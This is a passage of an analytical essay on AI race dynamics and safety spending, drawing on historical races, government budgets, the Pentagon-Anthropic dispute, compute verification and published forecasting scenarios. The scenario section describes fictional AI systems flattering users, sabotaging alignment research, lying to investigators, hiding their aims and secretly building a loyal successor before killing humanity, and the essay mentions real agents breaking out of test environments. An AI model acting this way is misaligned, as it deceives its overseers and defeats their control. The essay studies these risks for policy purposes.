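
A later trial of Sputnik V with about 20,000 participants reported 92 percent efficacy, although outside scientists questioned the data. The early approval didn't lead to a known disaster. But neither the European Union's regulator nor the World Health Organization approved the vaccine while demand was high, which reduced the benefit of being first. The other companies didn't abandon their trials to catch up.

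Governments made it easier for vaccine companies to wait for trial results. The US spent more than $10 billion on vaccines, partly so that companies would manufacture doses before anyone knew whether they worked. A company could run a long trial without delaying production, and several could expect to sell everything they made. A government could do the equivalent for AI by paying for safety research and guaranteeing that the company in second place would still have customers.

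The vaccine race looks like the best example of competitors paying for safety before an accident, but the vaccine makers were following rules that had developed over decades in response to earlier disasters. In 1962, for example, the US Congress required drug makers to prove that their products worked, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad.

### When competitors paid

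| Case | How close the rival was | What safety cost | Who could enforce it | Before or after an accident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atmospheric ignition | The scientists feared Germany was close, but it was far behind | Some theorists' time | Nobody outside the project | Before |
| Nuclear weapon safety | The Soviet Union could strike within minutes | $23 million for the first coded locks, and millions more for other changes | The president, the defense secretary and Congress | Both, but refits waited sixteen years |
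| Moon race | Close enough to affect Apollo 8 | Twenty months without US crews and eighteen without Soviet ones | Congress in the US, and political leaders in the Soviet Union | After |
| 737 MAX | Airbus was about sixteen months ahead | Twenty months on the ground and more than $20 billion | Aviation regulators | After two crashes |
| COVID-19 vaccines | Days or weeks among the leaders | Trials of 30,000 people or more, and weeks of pauses | Drug regulators | Before, under rules that followed earlier disasters |

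How close the race was didn't determine how much competitors spent on safety. Pfizer and Moderna were in a closer race than Boeing and Airbus, but both completed large trials before the public received their vaccines, while Boeing played down its new software to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. The main difference seems to be that the FDA enforced the same clear requirement on both vaccine makers, while Boeing could persuade its regulator to accept less. This supports the view that shared rules can let companies spend on safety without falling behind in a close race, and suggests that the rules have to be hard for a company to interpret in its own favor.

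How visible a failure was also mattered. A launch-pad fire and a second crash within five months were hard to dismiss, and each was followed by a halt of about twenty months. The government kept the near miss at Goldsboro mostly secret, so the public could do little to demand safety changes. Sandia's engineers spent years showing officials burned circuit boards from their tests, and briefed thousands of people, before a senator and the press helped them succeed.

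People also acted before an accident when the precaution took little effort, as with the ignition check, or when someone powerful insisted on it, as Kennedy did with the coded locks despite the military's objections. No competitor in the five cases voluntarily gave up a large part of its lead to prevent an unprecedented disaster. This is evidence against AI companies voluntarily shifting a large amount of labor to alignment, though five cases are too few to rule it out.

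### Why AI could be different

These cases are famous partly because something went wrong or nearly did. Suppose competitors fixed the main hazard in 80 of 100 technology races and had a disaster in the other 20. Historians and official inquiries would write mostly about the 20, and a reader would conclude that competitors usually neglect safety. The cases are better evidence of how safety fails or succeeds under pressure than of how often each happens. Ord similarly warns that the history of the atomic bomb is like another traveler's account of "a nearby land" rather than a map.

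A more serious difference is that people could recover from every accident in these cases. Investigators examined the wreckage, engineers found the cause, and the next spacecraft or airliner was safer. Even the large vaccine trials were too small to detect the very rare blood clots that AstraZeneca's vaccine caused. Doctors found the clots after millions of people had received the vaccine, and governments then restricted its use. If a highly capable AI system took control, there might be nobody left with the power to investigate or change anything.

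Igniting the atmosphere is the only one of these dangers that nobody could have learned from by experience, so it is the closest parallel to the worst AI disasters. It is encouraging that the scientists looked for the danger in advance, but they could settle the question fairly well with known physics. Nobody has a comparable theory that predicts whether a much more capable AI system will be aligned. Vaccine trials aren't a good model either, because an AI system, unlike a virus, might behave differently when it is being tested.

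AI developers can also reassign their AI workers within a day, while NASA needed engineers who already knew the Apollo spacecraft in order to redesign it. If a developer knew which problem to work on, a pause of a few months might therefore achieve more than one would expect from NASA's twenty-month pause in crewed flights after Apollo 1.

The AI incidents of July 2026 were visible and recoverable, and the companies responded much as competitors in these earlier races had, by pausing some work and fixing what had failed. If this pattern continues, they will spend most on the dangers that accidents have already revealed. NASA made its cabin far less likely to burn, then took a new risk with Apollo 8. A developer could likewise become very good at keeping today's agents inside their test environments while doing little to prepare for a stronger system that hides its aims until it no longer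 needs to.

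## What governments would spend on safety in a security race

Governments were the competitors in three of the five earlier races. They may direct AI development too, because they increasingly see it as a source of military power. A state could devote a much larger share of its resources to safety than a company can, but it might also care more about winning.

### What a state could afford

Governments pay for armies and basic science without expecting a financial return, and they could pay for alignment research the same way. They should also, at least in principle, count their citizens' deaths as a loss.

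Governments can also set rules for every developer in their country. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require pacing today with almost no further preparation, though preparation would make it cheaper and more effective.

A government could go further and merge the companies into one national project. Suppose three companies each own a fleet of 100,000 chips, as in the invented example, and do largely the same capabilities research.

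| Arrangement | Capabilities chips | Customer chips | Safety chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three separate companies | 180,000 | 90,000 | 30,000 |
| One project at a single company's old pace | 60,000 | 90,000 | 150,000 |
| One project at full speed | 180,000 | 90,000 | 30,000 |

The project in the second row raises safety's share of compute from 10 to 50 percent by ending the duplication, without slowing down or turning away customers. Real companies try different ideas, so merging them would lose some progress. But the people in charge could instead spend the freed chips on capabilities, as in the third row. Under the two formulas for research progress used earlier, three times the labor and compute would make capabilities research 1.9 to 3 times as fast.

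Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, made the best-known case for state involvement in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the US government would be running some form of superintelligence project by 2027 or 2028, partly because private companies couldn't protect their models from Chinese spies. He thinks safety depends on a comfortable lead, because a project only two months ahead of China couldn't stop to solve an alignment problem the way one two years ahead could. He also argues that developers should be willing to spend a large fraction of their compute on automated alignment research during an intelligence explosion.

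His argument assumes that the project would spend any lead it gained on safety, and that China wouldn't respond to an American national project by starting a bigger one.

### What a state might want instead

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought tentatively concluded that centralizing Western AGI development would be a mistake. A single project would end the race among Western companies, but it could intensify the race with China. They are unsure whether it would lengthen the West's lead, because pooling chips would help but less competition might hurt. Their main worry is that a single project would concentrate too much power in too few hands.

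Losing rivals would also remove some of the pressures that favor safety today. Researchers who objected to the project's conduct would have no competing developer to join. If the work was classified, they couldn't describe the problem in public, as Coxon did when he left Anthropic, without risking prosecution. Outside scientists couldn't check the project's evidence that its systems were aligned, just as nobody outside the Manhattan Project could check whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

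States may also mind losing more than companies do. Armstrong and colleagues call this enmity, and in their model the leader's safety level is its lead divided by its enmity. Suppose a company has a lead of 0.1 over a domestic rival and their enmity is 0.2, so its safety level is 0.5. A national project might have a lead of 0.3 over its foreign rival. But if enmity between the two states is 0.8, because each fears that the other's AI would end its independence, the project's safety level is only 0.375 and its chance of disaster is 62.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for the company. In this model, nationalizing AI reduces the risk of disaster only if it increases the lead by a larger factor than it increases enmity.

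Nobody has measured either quantity, so what governments spend and how they behave now are better guides.

### What governments spend now

The UK's AI Security Institute, where Bowkis and some colleagues work, is probably the best-funded public body devoted to the safety of advanced AI. In 2025 it reported funding of about £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the federal standards agency. Congress allowed CAISI up to about $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year.

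Defense budgets are much larger. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for the same fiscal year. In July 2025, it awarded Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The next table shows how long each of these sums would pay for the use of 1.7 million H100-equivalent chips, at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had that many at the end of 2025.

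| Public money | Amount per year | Time it would buy on all of OpenAI's chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million | 3 hours |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $88 million | 26 hours |
| The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic | Up to $100 million | 29 hours |
| The Pentagon's request for autonomous systems | $13.4 billion | 164 days |

The comparison is unfair in some ways. Most of the money for autonomous systems pays for drones and other hardware, not AI research, and other agencies also fund some safety research. But neither safety body could afford as much alignment research as a leading company could. The institute also tests models for dangerous abilities, so only part of its budget goes to alignment. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research by others.

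The institute's access to compute is similarly small. It can use Britain's national research computers. The most powerful of these in 2025, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. Even with the whole machine to itself, the institute would have about 0.3 percent as many chips as OpenAI. CAISI's compute is harder to establish.

Britain's safety spending looks better as a share of its own AI spending. In 2025 its government set aside £2 billion for a national AI plan lasting about four years. Four years of the institute's budget would come to 13 percent of that, about twice the share of research compute that Anthropic estimated it spent on safety. However, Britain isn't trying to build superintelligence, and Google DeepMind, though based in London, belongs to an American company. A government outside the race gives up little by funding safety, so Britain's example isn't much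 evidence of what the US or China would do.

### What China requires and researches

China regulates AI more strictly before release than the US does. Since 2023, companies have had to register chatbots and similar services with the authorities before offering them to the public. A 2024 technical standard sets out how to test the models, using a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The model has to refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it shouldn't answer.

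These rules are good evidence that a state can make competing companies spend money on safeguards. But the standard begins with political content, such as material that undermines "core socialist values", and a model with hidden aims could pass every test. The rules apply only to services for the public, so a company could use an unregistered model for its own research.

Official concern has broadened since then. In September 2025, Chinese standards bodies published a nonbinding governance framework that discusses the possibility of people losing control of AI. Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024.

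The best count of Chinese safety research comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. Its *State of AI Safety in China* (2025) found that Chinese groups had gone from publishing about 11 technical papers a month on the safety of advanced AI to about 26 over a year, which is rapid growth from a low base. But the count has the same weaknesses as the counts of Western companies' publications, and there is no Chinese equivalent of Anthropic's 6 percent figure, so there is no direct evidence that China would neglect alignment or that it would take alignment more seriously than the US.

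### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has mostly chosen agreements with companies over laws. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised this approach when the administration announced an accord with companies on September 29, 2026. The signers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) promised safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) calls the commitments voluntary but "morally binding" and reports that Congress could still legislate later.

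On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

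A company could meet all these deadlines without moving any AI labor to alignment. The White House statement sets no minimum size for the internal team and no minimum share of compute for safety. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should monitor models' alignment in critical areas, so that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Unexpected access describes the failures of July 2026 well, but preventing it is a narrower aim than finding out whether a much stronger system would be trustworthy.

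Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues more broadly in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Boeing's influence over its own certification is a reason to take this criticism seriously. Still, outside auditors at six companies would be a real change. If the government later wanted to know each company's safety share, auditors who could measure it would already be in place.

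The administration has also set up a voluntary government review of new models, which lasts up to 30 days before release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that officials asked for models as close to launch as possible and hadn't clearly defined which models qualified. A review just before launch can still examine what customers might do with a model, but it comes too late for the plan to have AI do alignment research, because the company may already have been using the model for months to build the next one.

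### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon was much more forceful when a company's safety limits restricted what it could do. In the fall of 2025, it told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on military use of Claude and accept a contract permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law didn't yet account for what AI made possible.

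On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to give in. If it didn't, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it.

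The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in August that this was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. But in September, an appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority found that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing authorized tasks, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to rehear it.

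The dispute concerned how the military could use Claude, not how Anthropic divided its compute. The two limits existed only in the contract, so Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically. But one of them depended on a judgment that the model wasn't reliable enough, and a developer would have to make the same kind of judgment if it suspected its newest system of hiding its aims. Other companies could see that disagreeing with the Pentagon might be expensive. Anthropic presented evidence of possible contract losses in the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

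A military has a strong interest in one part of alignment, because it needs weapons and analysts that follow orders. A model that secretly refused a task would be misaligned from the Pentagon's point of view. A state-directed project might therefore spend heavily on making AI obedient in situations it could test. The dispute gives more reason to doubt that such a project would listen to people who said a system wasn't ready.

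Governments can use the same legal powers to promote safety. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to order developers to report their safety test results, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An election can completely change how a government uses its power over AI companies, which makes a long-term commitment to alignment harder to rely on.

### The US-China incident channel

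In February 2026, the American delegation to an AI summit in India promoted "the rejection of global governance", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Seven months later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the US and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They also created a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to the two governments' statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

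Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reported that, before the summit, economic officials had discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats. The two leaders don't seem equally worried. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that AI must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026)).

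An incident channel between the US and China could make an accidental war less likely. If an American company's agents broke out of a test and attacked a Chinese bank, a quick call might persuade China that the US government hadn't ordered the attack. But the channel would not make either country slow down, and neither government has promised to put any share of its AI labor into safety.

### What states could verify about each other's compute

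A promise of that kind would be worth more if each state could check that the other was keeping it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains that compute is a good place to start because advanced AI needs large clusters of chips, which are easier to find than code or data, and because one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. The board thinks inspectors could soon verify how much compute a developer has, where it is, and how the developer divides it between training and inference.

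That division is of little use for estimating safety spending. AI workers run as inference whether they are doing alignment research, doing capabilities research or answering customers. Reinforcement learning makes the division even less clear, because much of the training time goes to generating attempts at tasks, which is also inference.

| Claim by a rival state | Could an inspector check it? | What it would show about safety's share |
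| --- | --- | --- |
| "We have a million chips at these sites" | Mostly, by tracking chips and power and visiting the sites | The total to divide by |
| "These chips aren't training a new model" | Partly, from power use and traffic between chips | Very little |
| "Only this approved model is running here" | Perhaps, with tools now in development | Which model does the research, but not its subject |
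| "A quarter of our AI workers study alignment" | Only by examining their work | The share itself |
| "We have no other chips" | Never with certainty | Whether the total is right |

Inspectors could add tamper-detecting power meters and traffic monitors to existing data centers. These wouldn't expose a state's secrets, but for the same reason they can't show what a computation is about. Amodo, a hardware firm, describes more precise tools in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The firm builds such tools, so it has an interest in their success. It is testing a system in which a checker repeats some of the recorded work and compares the results. That could confirm that a set of chips ran a particular program, but somebody would still have to decide whether the program was alignment research.

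States could avoid part of this problem by adapting Lifland and colleagues' proposal that companies publish their safety work. Each state would set aside certain chips for alignment, publish the code and results, and let the other rerun a sample of the experiments in a neutral data center that both had built and guarded. Each state could then prove that it had done at least the work it published, without revealing anything about its other chips. If the work was useful, it might also make the rival's systems safer. The method would fail for research that was dangerous to publish, such as tests of a model's hacking ability, and a state could fill its quota with worthless experiments.

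Hidden chips would distort the share as well. If a state proved that 250,000 of its million declared chips did alignment research, but hid another 300,000 in a secret data center, its true safety share would be 19 percent rather than 25. The state could also rent chips in a third country, a problem the UN Scientific Advisory Board raises. This cheating might be tolerable if the agreement was meant to guarantee a minimum amount of alignment research, but 300,000 secret chips working only on capabilities could ruin an agreement meant to stop either side from pulling ahead.

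The board reports that expert estimates for when rivals could rely on verification built into chips range from two years, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, to never. Even two years is twice the twelve months Cotra treats as the default for crunch time, so states that waited until AI research was fully automated to start building these tools would probably get them too late. Money is a much smaller obstacle than time. At $50 million, the work would cost less than 0.5% of what the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems in a single year.

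## How published AI scenarios depict the choice

Forecasters have written scenarios to work out how an AI race might go. These are detailed stories that follow companies and governments month by month. The writers have to decide who makes each choice, what those people know and what happens next, which makes gaps in their reasoning easier to spot. Kokotajlo and his colleagues also use scenarios to test policies by spelling out how a proposal would work in practice, which they call "scenario scrutiny", according to a Lawfare interview with him.

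A coherent scenario can still be unlikely. If it has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has about an 11 percent chance of happening. A scenario can show that a plausible series of decisions leads to an outcome, but not that the outcome is probable. Some authors therefore write several scenarios. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank CFG, has five, each with two endings, that differ in how fast AI improves and how many developers control it.

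### OpenBrain's decision

The best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In March 2027 the company develops Agent-3, which is better at coding than any person. By June it uses 6 percent of its compute to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25 percent to run experiments, and its algorithms improve ten times as fast as they would without AI. *AI 2027* gives no figure for alignment, and its chart of OpenBrain's compute has no category for it.

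*AI 2027* considers, in a footnote, spending 1 percent of compute on monitoring. If the monitor takes a tenth as much compute to run as the model it checks, the footnote calculates, it can check a tenth of the model's work. This seems to assume that the model uses all of OpenBrain's compute. If the model used only 6 percent, as Agent-3 did in June, that 1 percent could cover all its work.

OpenBrain does try to have AI do alignment research, following the steps that Leike and Sutskever described in 2023. It first trains Agent-3 to be honest and obedient, with partial success. Agent-3 isn't plotting against anyone, but it tells people what they want to hear. OpenBrain then tests whether it can trust Agent-3 and gets inconclusive results, but still uses it to help align the next model, Agent-4. This fails, partly because the Agent-3 copies can't distinguish good alignment work from work that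 only looks good, and partly because OpenBrain's leaders won't give up much performance for safety. The window lasts about six months, from Agent-3 in March to Agent-4 in September.

The safety team then finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. It does better on some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to it, which could mean the noise is disrupting sabotage. Tools that read its internal activity suggest it often thinks about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during tasks that give it no reason to. Experiments on deliberately misaligned models show that OpenBrain's methods could miss a scheming AI. None of this proves that Agent-4 is scheming. The team wants to stop using it and go back to Agent-3, but OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

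After a whistleblower leaks the team's memo, the government and OpenBrain set up a joint committee to oversee the company. The committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6 to 4 to slow down in the other, so two members switching sides would change the outcome.

In the race ending, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs. It has about ten human alignment researchers, helped by many copies of Agent-3 whose judgment they can't trust. The 300,000 copies of Agent-4 secretly design a successor loyal to Agent-4. China offers major concessions for a pause, but OpenBrain tells the president there is no reason to stop while the US is winning. The AI systems kill all humans by mid-2030, as recounted in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

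In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts the private link between copies of Agent-4 and brings in several dozen outside experts, which gives it about five times as much alignment expertise. The experts question isolated copies about their earlier research and catch them in contradictory lies. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and restarts Agent-3, a weaker model, which gives it another chance to work on alignment. Its next system, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but it speeds up research only about 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4.

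The safety tax in this ending uses up OpenBrain's whole lead, and DeepCent catches up by December. OpenBrain recovers because the president uses the Defense Production Act to make OpenBrain's American rivals sell it most of their chips, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent. The slowdown ending therefore gives little support to the idea that a company's own lead could give it enough time for alignment. Even with the extra chips, OpenBrain refuses when some people beg for more time before building on a superintelligent model in 2028, because DeepCent is close behind. The story ends well because the alignment work done by then turns out to be good enough.

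The scenario keeps its story clear by making the choice a single vote, but a real company would make many smaller decisions about how to use its AI labor in the months before that vote. If OpenBrain had assigned a third of its Agent-3 copies to alignment in June, about 83,000 copies would have been working on it before Agent-4 existed. They might not have solved it, since humans still had to work out which results to believe.

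The authors wrote AI 2027's race ending first, because it seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending by looking for the most likely way that humans could stay in control from the same starting point, but they don't recommend everything people do in it. They are also unsure how much effort a leading company would put into catching a scheming AI, and say it could be significantly more or less than the fictional company OpenBrain puts in. Using the scenario as evidence that companies will neglect alignment would be circular, because the authors wrote that neglect into the story.

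### A closer race

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes one of these assumptions by giving OpenBrain two strong rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only one month behind. It adds them because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026.

A one-month lead would make the choice to slow down much harder for OpenBrain. In the original slowdown ending, it loses a two-month lead in about two months, so with half that lead it would probably fall behind before it had learned much from Safer-1. But if all three companies were American, the government could help more easily by making a rule that bound them all, which it could not do with DeepCent.

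### A deal with China, or a fight

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes what its authors think should happen. In the main story, Plan A, the US and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Without intervention, it would have arrived in 2030.

The fullest summary of Plan A is Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the earlier scenario and contributed some writing to this one. In the scenario, a series of alarming AI advances in the late 2020s convinces the US government that it has lost control of the situation. The government also believes that slowing down alone would let China get ahead, so the president proposes joint regulation. China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. The scenario deliberately has America make only good decisions, while other countries act in their own interests and cheat when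 it benefits them.

The two governments take control of the supply of new chips and track down about 98.5 percent of existing ones, which they move to data centers that each side can inspect. The authors assume that China hides the other 1.5 percent and uses them to develop dangerous military AI, but calculate that this would take more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, both countries raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same rate.

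In Plan A, AI development pauses in the mid-2030s at systems about as capable as the best human experts. Billions of these systems then work on alignment inside guarded data centers, monitored by AI systems from other companies and countries. Astral Codex Ten describes about ten years of this work, though a pause from the mid-2030s to 2040 would last closer to five, and projects tens of billions of researcher-years of alignment research. A team of 500 people would need 40 million years to do 20 billion researcher-years. With so much labor available, the share spent on safety hardly matters in Plan A. Alignment gets its labor because capabilities are held constant while the supply of AI workers grows.

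A long pause is dangerous because treaties break down, and better chips and algorithms make it easier to build dangerous AI in secret. Kokotajlo warned in his interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that if the deal collapsed, the race would resume with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute as before. He would therefore want the countries to destroy the data centers built since the deal if it failed. Plan A would let the pause continue if alignment remained unsolved.

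Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimated how much time his plans would provide. Plan A provides ten years. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Plan C provides two to nine months, which come from a leading company's own lead. Plan A thus gives researchers 13 to 60 times as long as Plan C.

In the Plan B branch of *AI 2040*, the US has no deal with China. The president merges American AI development into one national project and sabotages Chinese data centers and chip factories, first by hacking them and eventually with military strikes. By 2031, analysts expect China to reach superintelligence within the year. The president can either hand control to AI systems that nobody is sure are aligned or go to war. *AI 2040* argues for rejecting both and looking for a better plan. It considers even a well-executed Plan B worse than Plan A,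 and says Plan B could easily turn back into an ordinary race.

| Scenario | What forces the choice | Who decides | Lead | Labor moved to alignment | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race ending, 2027 | A leaked memo with circumstantial evidence | Committee of company leaders and officials, 6 to 4 | Two months | Almost none | AI kills everyone by mid-2030 |
| Slowdown ending, 2027 | The same memo | The same committee, 6 to 4 the other way | Two months, soon used up | Dozens of outside experts, then hundreds, with AI doing most of the work | Aligned superintelligence |
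| Plan A | Alarming advances in AI | US president and Chinese leaders | The US accepts a tie | Billions of AI workers for years | Aligned AI around 2040 |
| Plan B | No deal with China | US president | Depends on sabotage | Unspecified | Handover to AI or war |

### What critics dispute

Critics mostly object to the political steps. One reader of the 2027 scenario considered the race ending the only realistic one, because the slowdown ending needed too much luck. JD Vance, the US vice president, had also read the scenario. When the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, a worry OpenBrain's committee shares in the scenario.

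Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. The US and China may both fear losing control of AI, but they would still have to agree on who keeps the technological lead, who inspects military sites and who gets the gains. According to Friedman, Plan A avoids this bargaining by giving China much of what it would want. This objection is strong against anyone who treats Plan A as a forecast, but weaker against the scenario's own claim, which is only that the plan is plausible enough to aim for.

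One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement noticed that it had no branch in which the US government takes over the AI companies. The reader suggested that a takeover might be politically easier than a deal with China if voters dislike these companies and candidates compete to sound tough on them. The reader also doubted that a government that truly feared superintelligence would leave it in private hands.

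The alignment steps are also uncertain. A reader suggested that AI systems might not be good enough at philosophy to settle what an aligned superintelligence should value. In the discussion *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the authors agreed that this was a big concern and wished they had thought about it more carefully. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if Plan A happens. The authors give the plan a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, so the combined chance that the world follows something like Plan A and avoids catastrophe is only about 4 to 17 percent.

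Other people who fear superintelligence would rather stop completely, as in Plan S. According to hardlyworking1 in *Executive summary*, the authors are sympathetic to this. They think the choice depends on how long a deal would last and how much researchers would learn from more capable systems. If a deal could last for a very long time, there would be less reason to build those systems early. If the deal would probably collapse within a few decades, as arms treaties have, they think it would be better to use that time to solve alignment.

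### What the authors have changed

*AI 2027*'s authors have revised their dates several times. When they published the scenario, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI to match people across most work, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. In July 2025 they added a year and a half to their median forecast for an AI that could do all of a company's coding. The Irish Examiner reported that a later update put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. By July 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his forecast earlier again, with a median of the end of 2028 for the full automation of AI research.

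These changes don't affect whether OpenBrain's choice is believable, but they affect how prepared governments would be when a real company faced it.

Kokotajlo has also changed his mind about putting a deal with China before serious rules at home, as Plan A does. He told Rodriguez and Cox that he would now have the US regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. One rule he suggests would require companies to use 80 percent of their compute for customers, leaving 20 percent for research and development. In the invented fleet of 100,000 chips, this would cut research from 70,000 chips to 20,000. If safety kept its 10,000, it would have half of the remaining research chips, but the rule wouldn't stop a company from cutting safety first.

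### How 2026 compares

The 2027 scenario got the early speed of automation roughly right. It has AI doubling or tripling the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by January 2027. That is close to Cotra's estimate for Anthropic in autumn 2026, although she measured from a different starting point. The scenario was less accurate about the race, since it put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind.

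Real developers have also been more willing to slow down than OpenBrain, at least in small ways. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after the incidents of July 2026. In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenBrain's chief executive, by contrast, pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise that lets the company continue at almost full speed.

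But a pause would be a far bigger sacrifice for OpenBrain. Its research reaches fifty times the ordinary pace in September 2027, so stopping all research for two weeks would lose it almost two years of ordinary progress.

The evidence also differed. The July break-outs were obvious, whereas Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, because it expects to gain more power by staying and appearing trustworthy. Anthropic's pretraining delay in November is a closer parallel, since no new incident prompted it, but it held up only one part of the company's research.

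Governments have done less than in either scenario. By December 2026 the US had no equivalent of the committee that could order OpenBrain to stop, and its agreement with China covered talks and incident reports. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had drafted a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, which would require companies to be more open about safety and authorize $100 million a year for CAISI. The funding would be ten times CAISI's maximum for 2026 and could help the government notice a real Agent-4, but it wouldn't by itself give those who noticed it the power to shut it down.
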